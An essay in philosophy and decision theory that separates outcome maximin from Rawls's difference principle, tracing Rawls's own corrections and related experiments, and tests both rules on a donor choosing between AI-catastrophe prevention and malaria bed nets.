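# Outcome maximin and the difference principle as two readings of helping the worst off

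## Two rules called maximin and the choice between AI safety and poverty relief

Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", is the name of two different rules. In decision theory, the study of choice when results are uncertain, it means choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In welfare economics and political philosophy, it means ranking policies or whole societies by how well the worst-off person fares. Both rules can be described as "putting the worst case first", but they can lead to different spending. Human extinction through artificial intelligence is a strong candidate for the worst possible outcome, so someone who follows the decision rule seems bound to spend on preventing it. Someone who follows the second rule seems bound to spend on poverty relief instead, because the worst-off people alive are among the very poor.

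The word "maximin" has two meanings. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, used it for choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, and noted that welfare economists, following the political philosopher John Rawls, use it for a principle about the worst-off classes. Below, "outcome maximin" refers to the decision rule, and "maximin equity criterion" refers to the principle for ranking distributions. "Extinction" means the death of all human beings, with no later generations. Bostrom's "existential risk" is broader, since it also includes futures in which humanity survives with its prospects permanently ruined.

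Both causes have a serious claim on money today. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relayed a BBC report. His figure is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, but many other researchers are also worried. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, about one in ten, were living on less than $3.00 a day in 2024. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, people this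 poor consume about $1.95 a day on average in 2026, against a world average of $22, and progress is practically at a standstill.

### Acts, states, outcomes and persons

An act is something the chooser can do. A state of the world is a way things might turn out that the chooser does not control, such as "a dangerous AI system arises". An act and a state together determine an outcome, which usually contains many people, some of whom fare better than others.

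In a small invented case, the world contains only two people, Poor and Rich. A donor can pay for either bed nets, which protect Poor from malaria, or Guard, a safety programme that, by stipulation, is certain to stop an AI catastrophe. In the safe state, no dangerous AI system arises. In the dangerous state, one does, and unless the donor has bought Guard, it kills both people when Poor is 20 and Rich is 40. Without nets, Poor dies at 25 in either state, unless the AI kills Poor first. Years lived are a crude measure of how well a life goes, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

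| Act | Safe state: Poor | Safe state: Rich | Safe state: total | Dangerous state: Poor | Dangerous state: Rich | Dangerous state: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 60 | 80 | 140 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Guard | 25 | 80 | 105 | 25 | 80 | 105 |

For a given act, one can look for the lowest number across states, to find the worst one, or across people, to find who is worst off.

### The minimum over states

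Let W(*a*, *s*) be the value of the outcome that act *a* produces in state *s*. Under outcome maximin, the donor finds the lowest value of W for each act across all states, then chooses the act whose lowest value is highest. The rule does not specify how to value outcomes. If the donor uses total years lived, the worst total is 60 under Nets and 105 under Guard, so the donor buys Guard. Those 105 years are the guaranteeable level, the highest total the donor can secure whatever the state.

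This verdict doesn't depend on the 140 years that Nets would yield in the safe state or on the probability of danger. Maximin would still recommend Guard if the figure were 1,400 years, or if the donor thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, accordingly calls the rule an extremely risk-averse or pessimistic standard.

The rule comes from statistics, where there was a good reason to leave out the probabilities. A statistician must use data to decide something without knowing which probability distribution produced the data. In a 1939 paper, the mathematician Abraham Wald treated two central tasks of statistics, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, as cases of a single decision problem. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, an entry in an online history of mathematics, the paper defined loss functions, risk functions and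 minimax decision rules. Wald (1949), *Statistical Decision Functions*, assigns a loss to each pairing of a decision with a true distribution, which in the simplest version is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one.

The candidate distributions serve as the states. A statistician often cannot justify assigning probabilities to them, and a minimax procedure doesn't require any, since it minimizes the largest expected loss. Minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the smallest gain, which is why "minimax" and "maximin" often name one idea. Wald proved that minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions, drawing on theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Under the rule, the chooser acts as if an opponent will see the act and then pick the most damaging state.

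### The minimum over persons

The maximin equity criterion ranks distributions, which list how well each person or group fares, by their lowest entry. Suppose that labourers and entrepreneurs are equally numerous and that three economic systems are available. Under strict equality, both groups stand at 10 on some index of advantage. A second system puts labourers at 14 and entrepreneurs at 30, and a third puts them at 12 and 60. The criterion ranks the second system highest, while ranking by total advantage would favour the third. Strict equality comes last on both measures, so the criterion does not require equal shares. It permits entrepreneurs a larger share as long as the arrangement that provides it leaves labourers better off than they would otherwise be.

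The difference principle has the same form but a narrower scope. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) states that social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged". The principle applies to the basic structure, meaning a society's main political, legal and economic institutions, and only within a framework that already secures equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It compares the expectations of representative members of social groups, whose positions Rawls measures in primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. A donor is not designing a basic structure, so using the difference principle to judge spending on bed nets requires a further argument. The maximin equity criterion has no such restriction and applies directly to the donor's table.

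If two systems both leave labourers at 14, but entrepreneurs get 30 under one and 35 under the other, the criterion ranks them equal, even though moving from the first to the second would make nobody worse off. A rule called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst positions, then the next if those are also equal, and so on up to the best. Rawls sets out this version as the "lexical difference principle", citing the economist Amartya Sen, and then sets it aside. He expects that when the better off can gain a great deal, there will also be some way to improve the position of the less advantaged, so such ties should be rare in real institutions.

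Applying the criterion to Nets and Guard takes an extra step, because each act leads to two possible distributions, one per state. The donor can judge ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows which state obtains, or ex post, by how people fare in each state. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the donor judges ex ante and puts the chance of danger at 10%. With Nets, Poor can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 years, and Rich can expect 76. With Guard, Poor can expect 25 and Rich 80. Poor is worst off under either act, and 56 is more than 25, so the donor buys Nets.

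This verdict does depend on probability. If *p* is the chance of danger, Nets gives Poor 60 − 40*p* expected years, compared with 25 under Guard. The worst-off person's expected life is therefore longer under Guard only when *p* is above 87.5%.

At a 10% chance of danger, outcome maximin alone favours Guard, because it leaves out probability. The example is therefore not quite a plain contest between caring about catastrophe and caring about Poor. A donor with no special concern for anyone, who wants the greatest expected total of years, would also buy Nets at 10%, by 132 years to 105. Nets gives an expected total of 140 − 80*p* years and Guard gives 105, so this donor switches to Guard when *p* passes 43.75%. Special concern for the worst off changes the choice only between 43.75% and 87.5%, where the expected total favours Guard and Poor's expected life still favours Nets.

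### Why a population resembles a set of states

Economists and philosophers gave the two rules one name because the rules apply to parallel choices, one between gambles and the other between distributions of well-being. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates the parallel with two cases. In the first, a worker with a dull, stable job worth 4 units of well-being can leave it for a start-up. There is a 20% chance that the start-up fails and the worker scrapes by at 1 unit, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. In the second, the same percentages are shares of the population. One policy gives everybody 4 units, while another leaves 20% of people at 1 unit, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7.

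Each way of assessing the gamble therefore corresponds to a way of assessing the policy. Averaging gives 4.01 for both the start-up and the unequal policy, which narrowly favours them over the stable job and the policy of 4 for everybody. Taking the minimum gives them both 1, which favours the stable job and the equal policy instead.

Averages and minimums are also points on one scale. On Buchak's theory of risk, a chooser starts with what is certain, then adds each further gain, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that much. If the weight equals the chance, the result is the ordinary average. If a cautious worker squares the chances instead, the start-up is worth 1 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.09 × 2) + (0.0001 × 1), or about 3.1, and the worker stays put. Outcome maximin is at the far end of the scale and gives no weight to a gain that arrives in only some states. A distinctly cautious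 donor who stops short of maximin can still choose Nets. In the Nets example, with danger at 10%, squaring the chances gives Nets 60 + (0.81 × 80) = 124.8 total years against Guard's 105.

Aversion to inequality among persons has the same mathematics as aversion to risk across states, so views about inequality can be placed on the same scale. The maximin equity criterion is at the far end, where a benefit counts only if it reaches everyone, including the worst off. Less extreme views give the badly off extra weight, but not all of it. Prioritarianism, for example, adds benefits across people but gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, arrive at the same parallel in a different way. They judge a policy by the well-being of the person at a chosen rank in the population, such as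 the median. A lower rank means stronger aversion to inequality, and Rawls's concern with the worst off is the limiting case at the lowest rank.

Manski and Mullahy nonetheless call the substantive difference between the two settings "profound". When a worker gambles on a start-up, only one state comes about. If the start-up succeeds, nobody lives the life that failure would have brought, and the worker took the risk on their own behalf. Under the unequal policy, a fifth of the population actually live in hardship, and other people's comfort does not compensate them. Someone can therefore consistently accept large risks for themselves and object to large inequalities between people.

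Rawls's original position is a thought experiment designed to remove the difference between a minimum over states and a minimum over persons. In it, parties choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be. To such a party, "I turn out to be a labourer" and "I turn out to be an entrepreneur" are two states of the world, so the two minimums are the same. This does not settle how much weight the minimum deserves. As Buchak notes, the economist John Harsanyi also reasoned from an original position and concluded that everyone's well-being counts equally.

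The donor, by contrast, knows who is poor and is ignorant only of whether the dangerous system will arise. Outcomes therefore vary across both states and persons, but the standard parallel covers only one of these dimensions at a time. Buchak assumes a fixed population and no risk in the social case, and Manski and Mullahy leave uncertainty about each person's outcome out of their analysis. A donor facing both dimensions must decide how to treat each. Outcome maximin on total years adds across persons and then takes the minimum across states, while the equity criterion on expected years averages across states and then takes the minimum across persons. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato extend the Rawlsian criterion to this harder case, in which society is uncertain what each individual will receive, and to do so they must distinguish ex ante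 from ex post.

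## Establishing which rule Rawls meant

Rawls used both rules, but for different purposes. In the original position, the parties can use outcome maximin to think about which principles to accept. The difference principle is one of the principles they accept, and it then applies to real institutions. Since the 1970s readers have disagreed about how far the difference principle depends on maximin, and Rawls eventually accepted some of the blame for the disagreement.

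The parties choose between whole packages of principles. Rawls's package contains two. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second governs social and economic inequalities, and combines fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so a society may not trade away anyone's basic liberties for higher incomes. The main rival is the principle of average utility, which favours the institutions that maximise citizens' average well-being.

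### The link between the rules in *A Theory of Justice*

In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls gives two arguments for his principles of justice. One starts from equality. No party can win special advantages and none has a reason to accept less than the others, so they begin with equal liberties, fair opportunities and an equal division of income and wealth. They then notice that some inequalities could leave everyone better off than equal division would, for instance by covering the cost of training. Because the parties started from equal shares, those who gain least from a proposed inequality have, "so to speak, a veto". The parties therefore reach the difference principle without weighing probabilities or fearing that they will end up badly off.

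The other argument uses outcome maximin. As an aid to reasoning, Rawls suggests thinking of his two principles as "the maximin solution to the problem of social justice". A person would choose them for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person's place, because the enemy would assign the worst place and the person would want it to be as good as possible. Rawls adds that the parties do not believe in any such enemy. The "veil of ignorance", his name for their lack of knowledge about themselves and their society, does not give them false beliefs.

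He illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Someone following maximin makes the third decision, which guarantees at least $500, while the other two risk losing $700 or $800. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the best average, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. But if the first circumstance has only a 10% chance and the other two have 45% each, the second decision averages $865 and the third $680, yet maximin still requires the third.

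Rawls writes that the maximin rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he lists three features of a situation that can make it reasonable: the chooser has grounds for sharply discounting any estimate of the probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule secures, and the rejected alternatives have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. The case for the rule is strongest when a situation has all three to the highest degree. The second feature would be absent for most people choosing from the table above, because they would care about the difference between $500 and $1,400.

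Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions that make maximin reasonable. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties have no basis for estimating what their society is like or where they will stand in it. His two principles secure a good enough minimum that a party has little reason to gamble for more, especially when that would put basic liberties at risk. And under the principle of utility, large enough benefits to others might justify serious losses of liberty for some people, though perhaps not serfdom.

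Rawls also saw that the two rules share a weakness. Under the difference principle, the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars could depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He compares this to a familiar problem with maximin as a decision rule. If one act yields either 0 or *n*, depending on the state, and another yields either 1/*n* or 1, maximin favours the second for every *n*, because 1/*n* is always more than 0. That may be sensible when *n* is 2, but when *n* is a million, the chooser gives up a chance of getting a million to guarantee at least a millionth.

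Rawls argues that such extreme cases cannot arise under the difference principle, because it operates alongside equal liberty and fair opportunity. He expects that in such a society more people will acquire scarce skills and large inequalities will tend to shrink. Even if he is right, this defends only a principle for institutions, not the decision rule outside the original position, where gambles can have any payoffs.

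### Rawls's corrections

In section 13 of the revised edition, Rawls writes that economists may want to call the difference principle the maximin criterion, but that he has "carefully avoided this name". One reason is that people generally understand the maximin criterion as a rule for choice under great uncertainty, while the difference principle is a principle of justice, mainly for the basic structure. He also worries that the name would suggest that his main argument for the principle assumes very high aversion to risk. He grants that the principle has some relation to such an assumption, but says that many of the considerations in its favour have nothing to do with risk.

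Rawls had earlier used "maximin criterion" for the rule about distributions. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) addressed economists who had begun to apply that rule to the design of income taxes. Rawls told them that this "maximin equity criterion" and the rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", and he set out to give reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. "Maximin criterion" therefore means the equity criterion in the article and the decision rule in the revised book, so readers need to know which text a quotation comes from.

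Rawls's fullest correction is in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), a late, shorter statement of his theory. He calls the formal resemblance between the difference principle and the maximin rule "misleading", and his earlier failure to explain this "a serious fault in *Theory*". He says that in his argument for the difference principle over other principles of distribution, "there is no appeal at all to the maximin rule". Many people had believed that the argument needed extreme aversion to uncertainty, which Rawls calls a mistake that his own exposition had encouraged.

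Rawls agrees with Harsanyi, who had attacked the maximin decision rule in a 1975 review essay, that proposing it for every choice under uncertainty would be "simply irrational". Rawls says he never proposed this. He had asked only whether maximin was a useful rule of thumb in the highly unusual conditions of the original position.

### Maximin for the liberties, reciprocity for the difference principle

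In the *Restatement*, Rawls separates the arguments by having the parties make two comparisons. In the first, they compare his two principles with average utility as the sole principle of justice. Here he does use maximin reasoning, and the three features return as three conditions, stated more exactly:

- The parties have no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities of the circumstances that matter to the people they represent.
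- The guaranteeable level, meaning the best worst outcome, is itself quite satisfactory.
- The worst outcomes of the other alternatives are significantly below that level.

Rawls thinks the maximin rule is a sensible guide if the third condition holds fully, the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory, and the first condition holds at least in part. He puts little weight on the first condition because he wants to avoid difficult questions in the theory of probability. He claims only that the parties lack well-founded probability estimates. They know that conditions in their society make a constitutional democracy possible, but not whether its people have the political will for one. He cites Germany between 1870 and 1945 as a country that had the economy, technology and educated citizens for a constitutional democracy but lacked the political will.

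The argument rests on the second and third conditions. Under Rawls's principles, a member of a small religious minority has the same liberty of conscience as everyone else, and enough income and wealth to use it. Restricting the minority's religion might benefit a large majority more than it harms the minority, and the principle of average utility would then permit the restriction. The parties act as trustees for people whose religion they don't know. A trustee could bet that the client belongs to the majority, but Rawls thinks a trustee who did so would not be taking religious convictions seriously.

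The parties are also making an agreement, which requires more of them than a private choice would. Someone who gambles and loses can try to recover, but a party to this agreement must accept the result for good and live by it willingly, whatever place in society the person it represents turns out to have. Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the "strains of commitment". He thinks nobody could sincerely promise to honour a principle that might take away their freedom of conscience.

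Rawls considers this comparison "quite decisive" for the basic liberties, but he says it gives little support to the difference principle. At most it shows that a society governed by the difference principle gives everyone adequate means to use their liberties, and other principles might do that just as well.

The second comparison therefore includes equal liberties and fair opportunity on both sides, so that it tests only the difference principle. The alternative, which Rawls calls restricted utility, maximises average utility while guaranteeing a social minimum. In the earlier case of labourers and entrepreneurs, strict equality gave both groups 10, the second system gave them 14 and 30, and the third gave them 12 and 60. If the social minimum is 11, restricted utility favours the third system, which has the highest average and leaves nobody below the minimum. The difference principle favours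 the second system because its worst-off group gets 14 rather than 12.

Maximin reasoning has little force here. A labourer at 12 is worse off than a labourer at 14, but has full liberties and a decent income, so the third condition for using maximin is not met. Rawls acknowledges this and leaves probabilities out of the comparison. His main argument is about reciprocity.

Moving from equality to 14 for labourers and 30 for entrepreneurs benefits both groups. Moving on to 12 and 60 benefits the entrepreneurs but leaves the labourers worse off. Rawls uses the term "conflict segment" for the range in which one group can gain only if the other loses, and he describes the difference principle as an agreement not to enter it. Under this agreement the better off may have more, but never to the detriment of the worse off. The agreement rests on the idea that people do not deserve their native talents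 or the social class they were born into, and that institutions should let them profit from such luck only in ways that benefit everyone.

Rawls adds three objections to restricted utility. To apply it, citizens would need a way of comparing well-being between people that they could all accept as reasonably reliable. Without one, they would argue endlessly about which arrangement gave the highest average. The principle would also require labourers to accept less over their whole lives so that entrepreneurs, who already had more, could have more still. Labourers would have to be moved by sympathy with the entrepreneurs' gains, which Rawls considers a much weaker motive than the tendency to respond in kind to what others do for us. Finally, a social minimum that covered only essential needs might keep the poorest from revolt but leave them withdrawn and cynical, without any sense that society's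 principles were their own.

These considerations are reasonable, but someone who cares a great deal about the 30 extra units for entrepreneurs could resist them. Rawls concedes that the second comparison is less clear and decisive than the first, and that the difference principle may have little support in contemporary political culture.

Rawls does not keep maximin entirely out of the second comparison, so "no appeal at all" is a little too strong. When he introduces the two comparisons, he says that the second makes no use of the maximin guidelines, but when he reaches it, he describes his argument as showing, in effect, that the second of the three conditions for using the maximin rule is satisfied or nearly so. These remarks are consistent only if that condition can matter apart from the rule. Perhaps it can, since both groups could find the labourers' position under the difference principle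 good enough to accept without choosing as if the worst were bound to happen.

### The worst outcome as a social position

To choose principles by maximin, Rawls writes, "we focus on the worst social positions that would be allowed" under each set of principles in various circumstances. His parties do not look for the worst thing that could happen to the world.

Let *x*(*P*, *c*, *i*) be the position of group *i* in circumstances *c* when principles *P* govern the basic structure. For each *P*, a party finds the lowest value of *x* across all circumstances and groups, then chooses the *P* whose lowest value is highest. A state of the world for such a party is therefore a pair consisting of a kind of society and a place in it.

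Rawls also limits the circumstances the parties consider. They know that their society exists and that its conditions are favourable enough for a constitutional democracy, if the political will is there. All the outcomes they compare contain living people in social positions. Human extinction is not among them, because it would leave no institutions and no least advantaged group. Rawls deals with what each generation owes the next in a separate part of his theory.

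Rawls rejected the suggestion, made by some readers of *A Theory of Justice*, that its use of maximin assumes a natural level below which a person's utility falls towards minus infinity. Death would be an obvious candidate for what lies below such a level, so this reading would have made it easy to extend his argument to extinction. Rawls's guaranteeable level is the situation of the least advantaged in a society that fully realises his two principles, so it depends on institutions. The intolerable outcomes below it are denials of basic rights, such as restrictions on a minority's religion.

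A donor might pay for Guard, the AI safety programme in the two-person example, because it has the best worst-case total. This rule has the same form as the one Rawls's parties use, but it compares the total years lived in each state instead of social positions. Following it may be sensible, and the donor can try to show that Rawls's three conditions also hold for AI catastrophe, but that argument would be the donor's, not Rawls's.

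A donor who pays for bed nets cannot simply cite Rawls either, because Rawls defends the difference principle as a fair agreement among citizens who cooperate in one society, and Poor may live in another country. Rawls is still closer to this donor, since he ranks institutions by how the least advantaged fare.

### The case for deriving the principle from the rule

*A Theory of Justice* gives some support to readers who think that the difference principle comes from the decision rule. On their reading, a party behind the veil might turn out to be a labourer, so under outcome maximin it chooses the system in which labourers do best, the second, at 14. The difference principle selects the same system based on the same number.

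Rawls also writes that if the original position makes this cautious attitude rational, "a conclusive argument can indeed be constructed for these principles", which include the difference principle. He says only later that maximin supports the liberties much more strongly than it supports the difference principle.

Harsanyi's criticism depends on this reading. If outcome maximin is an irrational way to choose, rational parties will not use it and will have no reason to adopt a principle that gives the worst off absolute priority. The reading still appeared in 2016, when *From risk to fairness* (Kappes, Kahane and Crockett) described Rawls as holding that people behind the veil should follow a risk-averse maximin strategy.

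The mathematician Roger Howe and the economist John Roemer made a more technical version of the case in 1981. They modelled the original position as a game. Once the veil lifts and people see their incomes, any group may withdraw and hold a new lottery over positions. If people care only about their expected income, everyone below the average wants to withdraw, because a new lottery offers each of them the average, and so no distribution is stable. The distribution that the difference principle selects is stable if people are so averse to risk that a group withdraws only if it can guarantee every member something better. Howe and Roemer concluded that the principle depends on extreme aversion to risk.

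Rawls replied that withdrawals and new lotteries are not part of the original position as he describes it. He also said that people would keep to his principles because their fundamental interests were already secure, not because they were unusually afraid of gambling. This is a good answer for the liberties but a weaker one for the difference principle, because a society under restricted utility also secures the liberties and a decent minimum. To explain why that society's labourers should have 14 instead of 12, Rawls has to go back to reciprocity.

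A utilitarian can also describe the parties' caution as maximising expected utility. If each person's utility falls steeply below the guaranteeable level and is almost flat above it, someone maximising expected utility would choose much as Rawls's parties do, with no special rule for the worst case. Rawls accepts that one can draw such a curve, but he denies that this makes his theory utilitarian. He argues that the curve's shape would come from what free and equal citizens need, and that any conception of justice can be written as maximising a "suitably doctored" utility function.

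There is little doubt that from 1974 onwards Rawls meant the difference principle as a standard for institutions and did not want it to rest on the maximin decision rule. It is less certain that the principle can be justified without maximin, since the reciprocity argument is the weaker of his two arguments. Someone who finds that argument unconvincing could still use maximin to defend the principle, but would have to apply the rule to choices about income, where Rawls thought it gave little support.

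Whether the difference principle rests on reciprocity or on maximin affects what it implies for the poor abroad. Reciprocity holds between people who cooperate with one another, while a veil of ignorance can hide a person's country as easily as their class, so the derivation from maximin would extend more readily to the whole world. Either way, the principle is about the worst-off people. Even readers who base it on outcome maximin use that rule to compare positions in society, so their reading does not rank catastrophes.

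### Attention to the minimum in gambles and in sharing

People may connect the two rules psychologically, whatever their logical relation. Someone who always looks at the worst result of a gamble may also look first at the poorest person in a distribution. The social psychologist Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2016.

Kameda (亀田, 2020), in *行動科学の視点から見た行動経済学*, a Japanese article on behavioural economics, traces the idea to research on food sharing. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, families keep roots and fruit largely among their kin but share game with the whole village. Gathering is reliable, but even a good hunter comes home with nothing almost half the time, so sharing meat works as insurance. If people have long shared to reduce risk, they may use some of the same mental processes to make decisions about sharing and about risk.

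Each participant answered 40 problems about sharing and 40 about gambling. Every problem offered three options, each made up of three sums of money. One option had the highest minimum, one had the most equal sums, and one had the largest total. In the sharing problems, the sums went to three strangers and the choice did not affect the participant's own pay. In the gambling problems, the participant had a one-in-three chance of each sum. The experimenters paid out real money afterwards.

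The screen showed only which sum in each option was low, medium or high. To see an amount, participants had to move the cursor over its box, and the amount vanished when they moved away. The computer could therefore record what they looked at and when.

To analyse the choices, the researchers scored each option as

*α* × (lowest sum) + (1 − *α*) × (total),

where *α* runs from 0, for someone who cares only about the total, to 1, for someone who cares only about the minimum. For example, suppose one option pays 100, 300 and 900, and another pays 250, 300 and 400. The first has the larger total, 1,300 against 950, and the second has the higher minimum. On this formula a person chooses the second option only if *α* is above 0.7. The formula fitted the choices better than two standard models of attitudes to risk did, in both kinds of problem.

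Kameda reports a strong correlation between a person's *α* for sharing and their *α* for gambling. People who gave strangers the highest minimum tended to choose safer gambles for themselves, while people who maximised the strangers' total tended to take more risk. Although their choices differed, participants of every type looked most often at the lowest sum just before deciding, in both tasks. In brain scans, concern with the minimum was associated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which people use when they take another person's point of view or imagine their own future.

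So there is a psychological reason why the two rules are easy to confuse. But the experiments do not test Rawls's argument about the original position. Participants knew that each result of a gamble had a probability of one in three, whereas Rawls's parties have no reliable probabilities. Some pocket money was at stake, and no option was intolerable. On Rawls's account, people in this situation have little reason to follow maximin.

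The match between the two tasks was also imperfect. In a commentary on the experiments, Kappes and colleagues note that participants were significantly more likely to choose the best minimum for other people than for themselves. One explanation they suggest is that choosing for others has moral consequences that choosing for oneself usually lacks. They also note that helping the worst-off person never required a large loss for the group in these problems. If a tiny gain for one person meant a huge loss for everyone else, people might choose differently, and their choices might be closer to prioritarianism than to maximin.

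*Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2021), a follow-up study, separated concern for the poorest from dislike of inequality. It had 36 students make 48 choices between two ways of dividing money among three strangers. One division had the larger total, and the other had both a higher minimum and less inequality. The students chose the second more often. From about half a second after the options appeared, the difference in minimums had a stronger effect on the cursor's movement towards that option than the difference in inequality did. The two differences were correlated across the problems (0.49), so the researchers relied on a statistical model to separate their effects. If the model is right, most of these students were closer to the maximin equity criterion than to strict equality.

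People show the same tendency when they distribute harm instead of money, though not overwhelmingly. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants chose between harming one person heavily and spreading a larger total of harm, measured in seconds, over a group. On average, they chose to harm the group in 59% of trials. To spare one person the heavier harm, they gave groups about 68 seconds more harm overall than individuals.

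## Applying maximin to the worst state of the world

To apply outcome maximin, a donor lists the available acts and the possible states of the world, finds the worst outcome each act can have, and picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In the two-person example, this procedure selected Guard, the AI safety programme, over Nets. But the example had only two states, and Guard removed the only danger in them. A realistic list has more states, and adding them changes which act the rule selects.

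### No act removes every route to extinction

Bostrom points out that nobody can eliminate existential risk. His example is a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. If one started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, it could reach us at any moment, and no charity could stop it. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every act. Bostrom concludes that maximin means choosing "the action that has the greatest benefit under the assumption of impending extinction", and that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He finds this implausible and prefers to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

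The problem appears in the example if we add a doomed state, in which a vacuum phase transition kills Poor at age 20 and Rich at age 40, whatever the donor does.

| Act | Safe state: total | Dangerous state: total | Doomed state: total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 140 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guard | 105 | 105 | 60 | 60 |

The two acts now tie, so the donor may choose either, even though Guard still saves 45 years in the dangerous state. Bostrom's conclusion about partying also depends on acts usually differing a little even if doom is coming. Suppose the nets spare Poor some bouts of malaria before the end, and this is worth half a year of life. The worst total under Nets is then 60.5, and maximin favours Nets. A party that gave Poor and Rich pleasure worth a year of life each would have a worst total of 62, so maximin would rank it above both.

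If the end is near, a donor who wants to help other people does best to fund whatever relieves the most suffering quickly, and medicine or cash for very poor people is a strong candidate. So maximin, which seemed to take money away from poverty relief, may favor it after all. It would do so because relief helps people sooner than prevention does, not because the poor are worst off.

Trying to prevent a disaster can make the worst case worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The treatment would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, while the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will recover only if treated, recover anyway, or die regardless. If it dies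 regardless, the total loss is 17 with treatment and 12 without, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Hansson accepts this and calls it the precautionary choice. An AI safety programme that might fail has the same structure, because if catastrophe comes anyway, people have also lost whatever else the money could have bought.

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that his remarks do not necessarily affect the welfare economists' maximin, which concerns the expectation of the worst-off classes. Expectations average over states, so an unavoidable doomed state lowers them but still lets them differ between acts. With a 10% chance of danger and a 1% chance of doom, Poor can expect 55.6 years under Nets and about 25 under Guard. Bostrom is right to say "not necessarily", because someone who looked for the worst-off person in the worst state would find Poor dying at 20 under both acts and would face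 the same tie.

### Ways to break the tie

The donor could break the tie by applying leximin to states instead of people. If two acts tie in their worst state, the donor compares their second-worst states, and so on. In ascending order, Nets yields 60, 60 and 140 years, and Guard yields 60, 105 and 105, so Guard wins at the second comparison. But this works only if the tie is exact. If the nets bring that half-year of relief, Nets wins at the first comparison, by 60.5 to 60, and the donor never considers the 44.5 more years that Guard would save in the dangerous state.

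Leximin also makes the answer depend on how the donor divides up the states. Suppose a third charity, Shield, is certain to stop an engineered pandemic but does nothing about AI. If the donor lists one AI catastrophe and one pandemic, both equally deadly, Guard and Shield each fail to prevent one, so they tie. If the donor splits the AI catastrophe into "an AI escapes control" and "somebody misuses an AI", and Guard stops both, then Shield fails to prevent two catastrophes and Guard only one. Leximin now favors Guard, although nothing about the world has changed. A donor who averages over states, weighted by probability, avoids this problem because splitting a state also splits its probability.

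Another repair is to ignore states whose probability is below some threshold. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that the next century carries a one in a billion chance of an existentially catastrophic stellar explosion and about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind. A threshold of one in a million would exclude the stellar explosion but keep an AI catastrophe.

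A probability threshold would not remove the possibility that the safety programme fails. Guard is certain to work only because the example stipulates it. A real programme might cut the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and any plausible threshold would count both risks. Extinction then remains the worst outcome whether or not the donor pays. This is a more serious form of Bostrom's objection than the vacuum phase transition, because it is not far-fetched. The threshold helps only if a programme moves the risk from above the threshold to below it, and few donors could hope to do that.

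Whether a risk reaches the threshold also depends on which decisions the chooser groups together. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes this point in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk, while the whole series adds a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 such decisions, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the threshold is 1%. No single decision reaches the threshold, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle doesn't determine the right grouping, and doubts that politicians will choose one broad enough to justify a ban.

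The donor might instead count only the states that the choice can affect. This removes the doomed state from the original table, and Guard wins again. Taken literally, this rule fails if the nets bring some relief before the end, because the choice then affects the doomed state too. To avoid this, the donor has to count only states in which the choice decides whether people survive. That assumes in advance that survival matters more than anything else the money could do, which is what the donor was trying to find out. The rule also still gives no weight to the probability that the programme will be decisive, so a programme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being decisive counts as much as one with a one-in-ten chance.

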